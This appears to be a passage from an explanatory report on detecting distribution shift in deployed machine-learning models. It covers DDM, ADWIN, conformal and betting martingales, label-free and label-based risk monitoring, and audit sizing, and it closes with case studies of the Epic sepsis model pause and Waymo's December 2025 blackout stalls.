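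### Rules that do not specify the new distribution

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in 2004. It needs only the sequence of right and wrong predictions. After i labelled cases, it computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p_i + s_i was lowest. DDM then applies two rules:

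- If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, it issues a warning and starts to collect cases.
- If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3s_min, it declares a drift and trains a new model on the cases since the warning.

If the error rate falls again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) assumes independent cases, a label soon after every decision, and a model whose error rate does not rise while conditions are stable. Gama and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 1,000 cases per period. When the correct rule reversed abruptly, a decision tree finished with an error rate of 8.1% with DDM and 49.0% without it. Under gradual drift, DDM helped the tree less, reducing its error rate from 20.5% to 10.9%, and a neural network barely improved. Gama and colleagues compared final error rates and did not measure detection delays.

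DDM detects a change more slowly after a longer stable period, because p_i averages over every case since the last reset. If errors arrived at exactly their average rate, a jump from 5% to 15% would trigger the alarm after about 160 cases when it followed 1,000 stable ones, about 450 when it followed 10,000, and about 1,400 when it followed 100,000. DDM also offers no guarantee on the average run length, because its nominal 99% confidence applies to a single check and it checks after every case. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) found that the drift detectors then in use seldom missed a change but raised many false alarms, which matters when every alarm triggers retraining.

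A newer method, ADWIN (for "adaptive windowing"), discards old cases once they no longer match recent ones. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users need not guess in advance how fast the world will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and considers many ways to cut it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

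ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it signals a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows in stable periods and shrinks after a change. This formula holds for independent values between 0 and 1, and δ limits the probability of a false cut at each step. As with DDM, a limit per step is not a limit for the whole run.

With 10,000 old cases and δ = 0.01, ADWIN detects a jump in the error rate from 5% to 15% after roughly 830 new cases. A refined threshold that accounts for the low variance of rare errors reduces this to about 320. That is still more than twice the classical limit of 131 cases, partly because ADWIN isn't given either error rate in advance. ADWIN also compares only averages, so it misses a change that makes very high and very low scores more common by the same amount.

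### Betting against "no change"

Repeating an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to each day's data for 100 days, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians have developed tests that remain valid however often one checks, and these are easiest to understand as a game.

A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new case before it arrives. The odds are such that if nothing has changed, no bet makes money on average. Each case multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor b_t that is never negative and whose expected value, given the past, is at most 1. If the wealth nevertheless becomes large, this is evidence of a change. Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise:

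P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. The inequality holds because no bet is favourable, so a gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an expected final wealth of at most 1. Since wealth cannot be negative, the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts.

CUSUM's likelihood ratio can also be treated as a fair bet. In the example, the gambler's wealth triples after an error and shrinks by about 11% after a correct prediction, so the average gain is zero at an error rate of 5%. CUSUM's reset to zero corresponds to a free top-up whenever wealth falls below 1. These top-ups let the gambler eventually reach any threshold even if nothing changes, so CUSUM can guarantee a long average run between false alarms but cannot cap the probability of ever raising one.

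A conformal martingale removes the need to know P₀. ("Martingale" is the mathematical term for a player's wealth in a fair game.) The monitor ranks each new score among a reference set of earlier ones and records the fraction p that lie below it. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The gambler can therefore bet with the factor

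b = 1 + η(p − ½)

where past cases determine η, the direction and size of the bet. With η = 1, a score above 90% of the reference set multiplies wealth by 1.4, and one above only 10% multiplies it by 0.6. Nine scores in a row at the 90% mark would take the wealth past 20.

Ville's threshold has to hold for every possible game, so it is often stricter than a particular monitor needs. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) run the monitor on separate streams without a change and record the highest wealth reached in each. For α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 such streams. With 99, the new threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. The guarantee covers only a monitoring period of fixed length, whereas Ville's inequality covers an unlimited one.

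### How new data can hide a change

Standard conformal martingales add each new score to the reference set, which keeps successive ranks independent. But after a change, the new scores contaminate the set. Suppose the set contains 100 old scores and all scores after the change are higher. The first new score ranks above 100% of the set. Once 900 new scores have joined, a typical new score ranks above only 55% of it. This is close to the 50% expected without a change, so the martingale gains little further evidence that a change occurred.

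*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports this effect in simulations. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not grow, because every case came from the same new distribution. Even when the shift followed a short stable period and lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten points, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

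One remedy is to stop adding new cases to the reference set. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales. The main one tracks a score for how far each prediction was from the outcome in labelled cases, and the second tracks only the inputs. When the second signals a change, WATCH freezes the reference set and gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs. It then raises an alarm only if the new scores look unusual against the reweighted set. An alarm without any change in the inputs points to concept drift.

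Prinster and colleagues measured the average delay in detecting concept drift on three datasets, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm capped at 1%. WATCH needed 116 cases on medical expenses, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. A sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks how often prediction intervals miss the outcome, needed 537, 603 and 803. An ordinary conformal martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the reweighting didn't speed up detection, but it did reduce alarms about mild changes in the inputs. With an average run length of 20,000 instead of the cap, WATCH's delays fell only to 102, 156 and 143 cases. Early versions of the paper omitted a condition from the theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

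### Monitoring against a fixed reference set

A fixed reference set creates a different problem. If its scores happen to be slightly low, every new score will look slightly high, and the gambler can profit from this error forever even though nothing has changed. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, showed that simply freezing the set inflates false alarms, especially when the set is small. They deduct a penalty from every bet:

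b = 1 + η(p − ½) − |η|ε, with ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)]

(up to a scaling factor). n is the size of the reference set, and ε is large enough to cover the set's random error with probability 1 − δ. The gambler now profits only if the average rank differs from ½ by more than ε.

The guarantee is weaker than α suggests, because the reference set may be unrepresentative. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 14.5%. The penalty also makes the method insensitive when n is small. For δ = 0.1, ε is 0.04 with 1,000 reference scores but 0.27 with 20. Shifting a bell curve by one standard deviation raises the average rank from 0.50 to 0.76, which is less than 0.27, so with 20 reference scores the gambler would typically gain nothing from the shift. In tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photographs, Shaer and colleagues' method beat the standard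 martingale once the reference set had about 500 images.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found a way to avoid the penalty. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that case t falls into gap j is exactly

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier new cases that fell into that gap. With 20 reference scores, the first case has a 1 in 21 chance of landing in the top gap. If it does, the gap is probably wider than average, and the chance for the second case rises to 2 in 22. Odds based on this formula already allow for an unlucky reference set, so the gambler cannot profit from one. The cap of α then holds on average over all the reference sets that the operators might have drawn.

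Kuang and Xia tested the method on small corrupted photographs from the CIFAR-10-C collection, using the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. The table gives the number of corrupted images each method needed to detect 80% of the corruptions.

| Reference images | Kuang and Xia | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
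| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

These corruptions were the most severe and began with the first image, which favors the method. The method also adjusts its odds to the new cases, so each successive case adds less evidence. With 20 reference images, the evidence per image falls to a tenth of its initial strength by the 190th image. In simulations with bell curves and 1,000 reference scores, the method needed only 10–23% fewer cases than Shaer and colleagues' method.

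In the same experiments, the rank-based methods, including Kuang and Xia's basic version, almost never detected a change within 1,000 cases if scores spread out equally in both directions. High and low ranks then cancel, and the average rank stays at ½. A second version, which bets on the distance from the middle rank, almost always detected such changes. Splitting the initial wealth equally between the two versions has only a small drawback, since at worst the better one has to reach 40 instead of 20.

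Kuang and Xia also proved that a small reference set limits every method that caps false alarms for all possible distributions. With 20 reference scores, no such method has more than about a 72% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a bell curve. Running the method longer doesn't remove this limit, because new data add nothing to what the operators know about the old scores.

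### Changes after a long stable period

Most deployed models run normally for a long time before a shock. During that time, Shaer and colleagues' gambler keeps losing small amounts to the penalty and has to win them back after the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the resulting detection delay on simulated scores that shifted by one standard deviation. The median delay was 24 cases when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 stable cases.

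Liu and colleagues' solution, published in October 2026, divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, with one starting at each case. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the stable period. A gambler who starts at case t gets a small share of the initial wealth, but this share shrinks only slightly faster than 1/t, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the stable period's length rather than in proportion to it.

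On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corruption, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, against 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. It detected 82% of the corruptions within 100 images, while the two older martingales detected none. False-alarm rates stayed below 5% for every method, except that the standard martingale reached 10% with 4,000 reference images. Computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of cases, which could strain busy systems. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with Kuang and Xia's, whose guaranteed delay grows with the square root of the stable period.

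Liu and colleagues proved that if a detector caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at α, its delay for some changes around case t must be of the order of ln(t/α)/D, even if it knows both distributions exactly. For a jump from 5% to 15% after a million cases, with α = 0.05, this expression comes to about 240 cases. CUSUM's worst-case delay does not grow with time, because CUSUM permits occasional false alarms. A team that can investigate a false alarm every few months may therefore prefer to set an average run length rather than a lifetime cap.

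Measured false-alarm rates also depend on the test data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports rates of at most 1% for a martingale monitor on four classifiers that screen prompts. However, the streams without a change were drawn at random from the same 500 scores used as the reference set, so the test could not show how the monitor reacts to new but ordinary prompts.

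Real streams also violate the assumption that cases are independent and come from one distribution. A shop's weekend customers differ from its weekday customers, and a monitor whose reference set contains only weekdays may raise an alarm every Saturday. Operators can compare Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, but each day then has only about a seventh of the reference data.

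## Telling harmful change from harmless change when outcomes are unknown

Unlike weekends, most changes in a model's inputs don't follow a schedule, and many are harmless. A change is harmful if it raises the model's error beyond a stated tolerance. Until the outcomes are known, the inputs alone are not enough to determine whether this has happened.

### Two futures with identical inputs

In a hypothetical emergency department, triage software sends home every patient with a cough and admits every patient with chest pain. In an ordinary month, 80% of patients have a cough, and 2% of them need admission. The other 20% have chest pain, and 30% of them could go home. The next month, the share of patients with a cough rises to 90%. Either a cold is going around, or a new virus has made patients with a cough ten times as likely to need admission.

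| Month | Patients with a cough | Cough patients who need admission | Software's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 2% | 7.6% |
| Cold | 90% | 2% | 4.8% |
| New virus | 90% | 20% | 21% |

The error rate falls with the cold, because cough patients are the easier group, but almost triples with the virus. A monitor without labels has only the inputs and whatever it can compute from them, including the software's scores. These have the same distribution in both cases, so the probability of an alarm is also the same. If the operators set the monitor to raise an alarm in at most 5% of cold seasons, it will also raise one in at most 5% of epidemics, no matter how many patients it covers or which test it uses.

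Telling harmful change from harmless change requires labels or assumptions about the change. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a monitor without labels can detect more than covariate shift if its designers make such assumptions. A common one is label shift, in which only the frequency of the outcomes changes.

Black-box shift estimation relies on this assumption. Suppose a classifier flags a share a of patients with influenza and a share b of patients without it, both measured on old labelled data. If a share π of today's patients have influenza, the classifier will flag a share s = aπ + b(1 − π) of all patients. The operators know s, so they can solve for the unknown rate:

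π = (s − b) / (a − b)

With a = 90% and b = 10%, a rise in flagged patients from 14% to 30% means that influenza rose from 5% to 25% of patients. The method works only if a and b differ. With more than two classes, the confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, must have an inverse. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses the same assumption to raise alarms case by case without true labels.

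The estimate is wrong if the assumption is wrong. For example, 5% of patients might still have influenza while an allergy season leads the classifier to flag 27% of the patients without influenza, and the share of flagged patients would again be 30%.

### Comparing old and new inputs

Most input monitors test whether a sample of new inputs differs from a sample of old ones, without assuming any particular type of shift. Statistical tests lose power when each input consists of thousands of numbers, and even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072. Developers therefore reduce each input to a short summary. This can come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them, or from the deployed classifier, which already computes a probability for each class.

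The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares these numbers one at a time. Let F_old(z) be the share of old cases with a value of at most z, and F_new(z) the same share among new cases. The test looks for the largest gap between them:

Z = sup over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

Ten output probabilities require ten tests. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the simplest correction allows each test a rate of only 0.5%. Suppose that one output is below 0.6 for 20% of the old cases and 35% of the new ones, and that this gap of 0.15 is the largest at any cutoff. With 100 cases in each sample, the gap would have to exceed about 0.24, so the test would not detect this change. With 1,000 in each, a gap of about 0.08 would be enough.

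The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers jointly. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old cases to the average similarity between pairs of new cases, then subtracts twice the average similarity between an old case and a new one. The result is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. Operators shuffle the old and new cases together many times and recompute the MMD each time to learn how large a value chance alone can produce.

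*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the historical benchmark for such tests. It altered handwritten digits and small photographs in ways that ranged from adding faint noise to removing a whole class, and compared many combinations of data summary and statistical test. The best combination applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the classifier's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000, compared with 36%, 54% and 72% for the same tests on raw pixels. The strength of the shift mattered more than the method. The best combination detected 54% of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect 54% of the small ones.

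Some of the changes the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on photographs of 100 objects from one side and then given photographs from the other. The tests correctly detected the difference, but accuracy did not suffer. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Researchers had treated the two sets as interchangeable for years, and the difference had done no harm.

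To judge whether a change was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then checked the deployed model's predictions against the true labels for the inputs rated most likely to be new. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of cases. Poor accuracy on these inputs is a useful warning, but they may be much harder than the average new input, so the check doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy. The method also can't select inputs to check under pure concept drift, because none of them look new.

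### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compares input monitoring with performance monitoring during a real shock, the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier for 14 findings. One drift detector used an autoencoder's summary of each image, one used the classifier's 14 outputs, and one combined the two. All three applied the MMD test. To check for drift during the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one period of about 30 days with 500 from a later one.

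The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed roughly stable through the first wave. The combined detector signalled both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, though with a delay. Doctors could tell without a statistical test that their patients had changed, so the stable AUROC did not mean that the data were stable.

Part of the explanation is that the AUROC covered only the 14 labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not among them. It measured how well the classifier ranked the old findings, not whether it recognised the new disease. Averaging also hides changes. When Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings moved more.

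The detectors also depended heavily on sample size when the patient mix was changed artificially. With 500 images in each sample, the combined detector never came close to detecting an increase in male patients, and with 4,000 it detected the increase only when it reached 40%. A large radiology department may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months, by which time the warning may be useless.

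Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. With 4,000 images, the combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not pick up an increase in those aged 65 and over until it reached 30%. An input monitor can therefore protect some patients better than others. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The study covers one type of image in one hospital system, and the researchers did not correct the tests for repeated use, which makes false alarms more likely.

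### Whether to monitor inputs or performance

Kore and colleagues regard performance monitoring as essential but insufficient. Labels may arrive late or cost too much to collect continuously, and software that extracts labels automatically can itself fail when the data change. Even a correct audit can become unrepresentative. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its patient mix. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If women now make up 90% of patients, the true rate is 18.8%, but the audit result stays the same. An input monitor would detect the change in patient mix, which would show that the audit needs a new sample.

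Podkopaev and Ramdas make the opposing case in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, concluding that an alarm should depend on a measured rise in error. Inputs change all the time, and a team that investigates or retrains after every change will often intervene unnecessarily. A shift can even lower a model's error, as the cold season did in the example above. In their simulations, conformal martingales, which are betting tests for any departure from "no change", behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, even though the tests' scores used true labels.

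The two camps mostly disagree about what an alarm should trigger. If an alarm starts an expensive retraining, Podkopaev and Ramdas have the stronger case. If it only prompts someone to label a few dozen recent cases, as Kore and colleagues suggest for settings where labels are slow or expensive, an occasional unnecessary alarm wastes little effort. But a team that labels cases only after an input alarm will miss pure concept drift, so it also needs a small audit that runs whether or not the inputs change.

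This need remains even though some papers report detecting concept drift without labels. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) presents two detectors for models that locate devices by radio signals or recognise faulty links. One of them has the deployed model label new data, keeps its most confident answers, and compares how well a second model learns from these and from the old data. The detectors reached F1 scores of 0.88–0.94 for location and 0.80–1.00 for faults, where 1 means no missed changes and no false alarms. The changes were new locations and new kinds of fault, which altered the measured signal strengths, so they could be detected from the inputs alone, unlike the change in the example of the cold and the virus.

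### Tracking the error against a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own monitor needs a labelled sample from before deployment and labels for at least some cases afterwards, even if they come late. Each labelled case has a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. The risk is the expected loss, and the running risk is its average over all cases since monitoring began. The operators choose a tolerance ε, such as five percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when

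L_t > U + ε

where U is an upper confidence bound on the old risk and L_t a lower confidence bound on the running risk after t cases. L_t remains valid however often the operators check it.

If the running risk never exceeds the old risk by more than ε, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong and L_t has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof requires a bounded loss and independent cases, but it allows any type of shift, including a distribution that keeps changing.

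In tests on distorted MNIST digits, only moving the digit within the frame consistently pushed a small neural network's error past a tolerance of ten points, although to a human eye this looks like the mildest distortion tested. Another model, which outputs a set of possible answers, was tested on photographs with three levels of artificial fog. Only the densest fog consistently pushed its error past a tolerance of five points. A test for changes in the inputs would probably have flagged the milder fog too, given enough images.

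After a long stable period, the running risk can be very slow to reflect a rise in errors. Suppose a model had an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases and now has one of 15%, with a tolerance of five points. The average since the start passes 10% only after another 10,000 cases, even if the operators know every outcome and need no safety margin. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This guarantees a minimum average run length, the average number of cases before a false alarm, instead of capping the probability of ever raising one. Shekhar and Ramdas developed a related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), with a shorter expected detection delay for larger rises in loss.

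Another approach is to test whether the current risk, meaning the expected loss, is still at most a fixed limit r. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this by betting against that claim. A case with loss z multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(z − r), where past cases determine the stake λ. The method does not require independent cases, but it needs a label after every prediction. On satellite images whose land use changed over five years, it had the shortest delays of the monitors with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the observed average loss with the limit was quicker but rejected some settings that were still safe. The betting method's delay bound still grows with the length of the stable period.

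### Predicting errors without new labels

When no labels arrive, a second model can estimate where the main model goes wrong. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train this second model on old labelled cases to predict the size of the main model's error from the input. The predictions are usually poor, so the researchers use them only to separate cases with a large error from the rest. They use additional old labelled data to choose thresholds such that at most 20% of the flagged cases actually have a small error, and then count flagged cases after deployment.

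Some flags are wrong, so the count needs a correction:

P(large error) ≥ P(flagged) − P(flagged, but small error)

Without labels, the monitor can measure the share of cases it flags but not the share of wrong flags, so it uses the value from the old data for the latter. The guarantee against false alarms therefore assumes that wrong flags do not become more common on average after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments where they knew the true outcomes, which an operator without labels cannot do. It held in only about half of the cases they tested. In the other half, the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

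In experiments with thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averages the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. For each version, a shift counted as harmful if that version would have detected it using the true errors. The researchers also trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and applied them to other states and later years. In these tests, the monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

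These figures come from a sensitive variant of the test that tracks only the large errors the second model flags. The variant that bounds the total rate of large errors had fewer false alarms but much less power, and it detected nothing on California house prices.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron, which trains a new model to agree with the deployed one on old data and disagree with it on new data. On a health survey with about 8,600 new cases, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou's monitor detected 74%, with 4% false alarms.

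The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed harm. In the emergency department, a second model trained in ordinary months would flag patients with chest pain, since 30% of them get the wrong decision, and pass patients with a cough. When the virus arrives, the share of chest-pain patients drops from 20% to 10%. The share of wrong flags drops too, so the assumption holds, and the monitor reports an improvement while the error rate almost triples.

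### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered monitoring avoids this failure by requiring at least some true labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add synthetic labels, which an auxiliary model such as a large language model assigns to every case. Let e be the deployed model's error rate on the cases with true labels. Let m_L be its error rate on those same cases according to the synthetic labels, and m_U its error rate on the unlabelled cases according to the synthetic labels. The estimate is

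R = e + η(m_U − m_L)

where η sets how far the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose 100 audited cases have a true error rate of 15% and a synthetic one of 10%, while 1,500 unlabelled cases have a synthetic rate of 12%. The audited cases were apparently a little easier than average, so with η = 1 the estimate rises to 17%.

If the audited cases are a random sample, m_U and m_L have the same expected value, so the correction averages zero and the estimate is unbiased even if the synthetic labels are very inaccurate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and obtain the same cap on false alarms, with no assumption about the auxiliary model. In the emergency department, the true labels of a few cough patients would reveal the virus even if the auxiliary model had no information about it.

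Good synthetic labels make the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between true and synthetic losses, and there are n labelled and N unlabelled cases, the best choice of η multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With 15 unlabelled cases per label and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimate falls by 60%, as if the operators had 2.5 times as many labels. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls by only 23%. The alarm improves less than the variance does, because the estimate can now fall below 0 or above 1, so the confidence bound has to allow for a wider range. If the auxiliary model is weak, using only true labels can be faster.

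In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, and false alarms were capped at a generous 25%. When noise in photographs gradually increased, the true risk passed the tolerance at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without any labels never raised one. When a language model began receiving harder questions, the true risk passed the tolerance at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and step 530 without. Using GPT-4.1 as the auxiliary model improved the synthetic labels and brought the alarm forward to about step 450. This shortened the delay by about 50 steps, but the monitor still needed about 170 true labels after the risk had passed the tolerance.

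### How many labels an audit needs

A single random audit can answer the question sooner if an input alarm or a complaint has already raised suspicion. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, which Podkopaev and Ramdas use for the old data, gives a sample size that works for any error rate. To be 95% sure that the true error rate exceeds the audited one by no more than d, operators need

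n = ln(1/0.05) / (2d²)

labels. That is about 150 for a margin of ten percentage points, 600 for five and 3,750 for two.

Detecting a large jump takes fewer labels, because low error rates vary less from sample to sample than this formula allows. Suppose the old error rate was 5% and the operators want to know whether it has reached 15%. They label 80 random recent cases and conclude that the model has deteriorated if it got at least eight of them wrong. By the binomial distribution, a model whose error rate is still 5% fails this check 4.7% of the time, and a model with an error rate of 15% fails it 93% of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% equally reliably takes roughly 1,300 labels.

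These numbers apply to a single audit. A team that repeats the audit every week needs one of the sequential methods, or false alarms will accumulate. The cases also have to be recent, because cases from before the change dilute the error. A random sample of 80 cases includes only about four from a group that makes up 5% of patients, so a failure confined to that group would probably go unnoticed unless operators sample the group separately.

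An audit is quick only when someone can establish the true outcome now. A radiologist can reread 80 X-rays in a day or two, but a lender can't yet know which of 80 new borrowers will default within two years. The lender can audit early signs such as missed first payments, but must then assume that these still predict default as they did before the shock.

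## Keeping a system safe between the alarm and the repair

An audit can confirm within days that a model has deteriorated, but the repair may take weeks. In the meantime, operators can switch the model off, fall back to a simpler rule, hand cases to people, restrict where the system runs, or let it answer only when its confidence is high. None of these measures changes the model, and all of them need preparation. Operators can also restore the previous version if a faulty update caused the errors, but this doesn't help after a shock because that version is just as out of date.

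### Switching the model off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Finlayson and colleagues, who described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021, attributed the problem to a distribution shift. COVID-19 also causes fever, so fever became a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis.

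Another possible explanation is that many of the alerts were correct. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. If so, retraining would not have reduced the alerts much. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, so the hospital would have needed to reduce interruptions more than it needed a better model.

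The pause probably did little harm. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, pausing the model spares staff about seven false alerts for every correct one they lose. Pausing another sepsis system, TREWS, would be riskier. When clinicians acted on its alerts within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when alerts went unaddressed, although other differences between the patients may explain part of this gap.

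A hospital can decide quickly whether to switch off a model only if it already knows what the model contributes, has given someone the authority to stop it, and employs staff who can still do the work without it. Some systems, such as a car in a traffic lane, are dangerous when they stop, so switching them off is not a solution.

### Falling back to a simpler rule

The moving averages that retailers used in 2020 needed no training, but somebody still had to know how accurate they were. Let m₀ be the model's error rate in normal conditions, m₁ its error rate after the shock, and r the error rate of the simple rule in either case. If the alarm is genuine with probability p, the rule is the better choice when

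p > (r − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose a model's error rate rises from 5% to 15% after a change, while a fallback rule is wrong 10% of the time both before and after it. The operators should switch to the rule once they think the alarm is more likely genuine than false. If the rule's error rate is 14%, they should be 90% sure the alarm is genuine before switching. A team that has never measured the rule's error rate has to guess how sure it needs to be.

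The fallback rule can also fail for the same reason as the model, so it is most useful when it does not depend on the signal that changed. Before AI, hospitals screened for sepsis using simple criteria based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Many COVID-19 patients would have met these criteria too. Similarly, yesterday's shipments understate demand if the warehouse was empty.

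### Handing cases to people

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote operator to confirm that it may proceed. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

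The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, said over 1,500 cars stalled. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That count may include some cars more than once. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

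Waymo's telephone line for emergency services broke down too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and one waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

That ratio can be enough on an ordinary day but far too low during a blackout. Suppose, with invented figures, that each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5, so more than 70 almost never do. If a blackout leaves 300 cars needing help half the time, the average rises to nearly 180, more than even twice the staff could handle. The calculation for ordinary days no longer holds because it assumes that requests are independent, and a shock makes them arrive together.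 A bank or hospital that passes its uncertain cases to staff faces the same problem.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Besides extra staff, operators need an order of priority for requests, a way to take cars off the road early, and a safe action for each car while it waits. During the blackout, Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. Stranded cars can be difficult to remove because they can block others, as some did during the blackout, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

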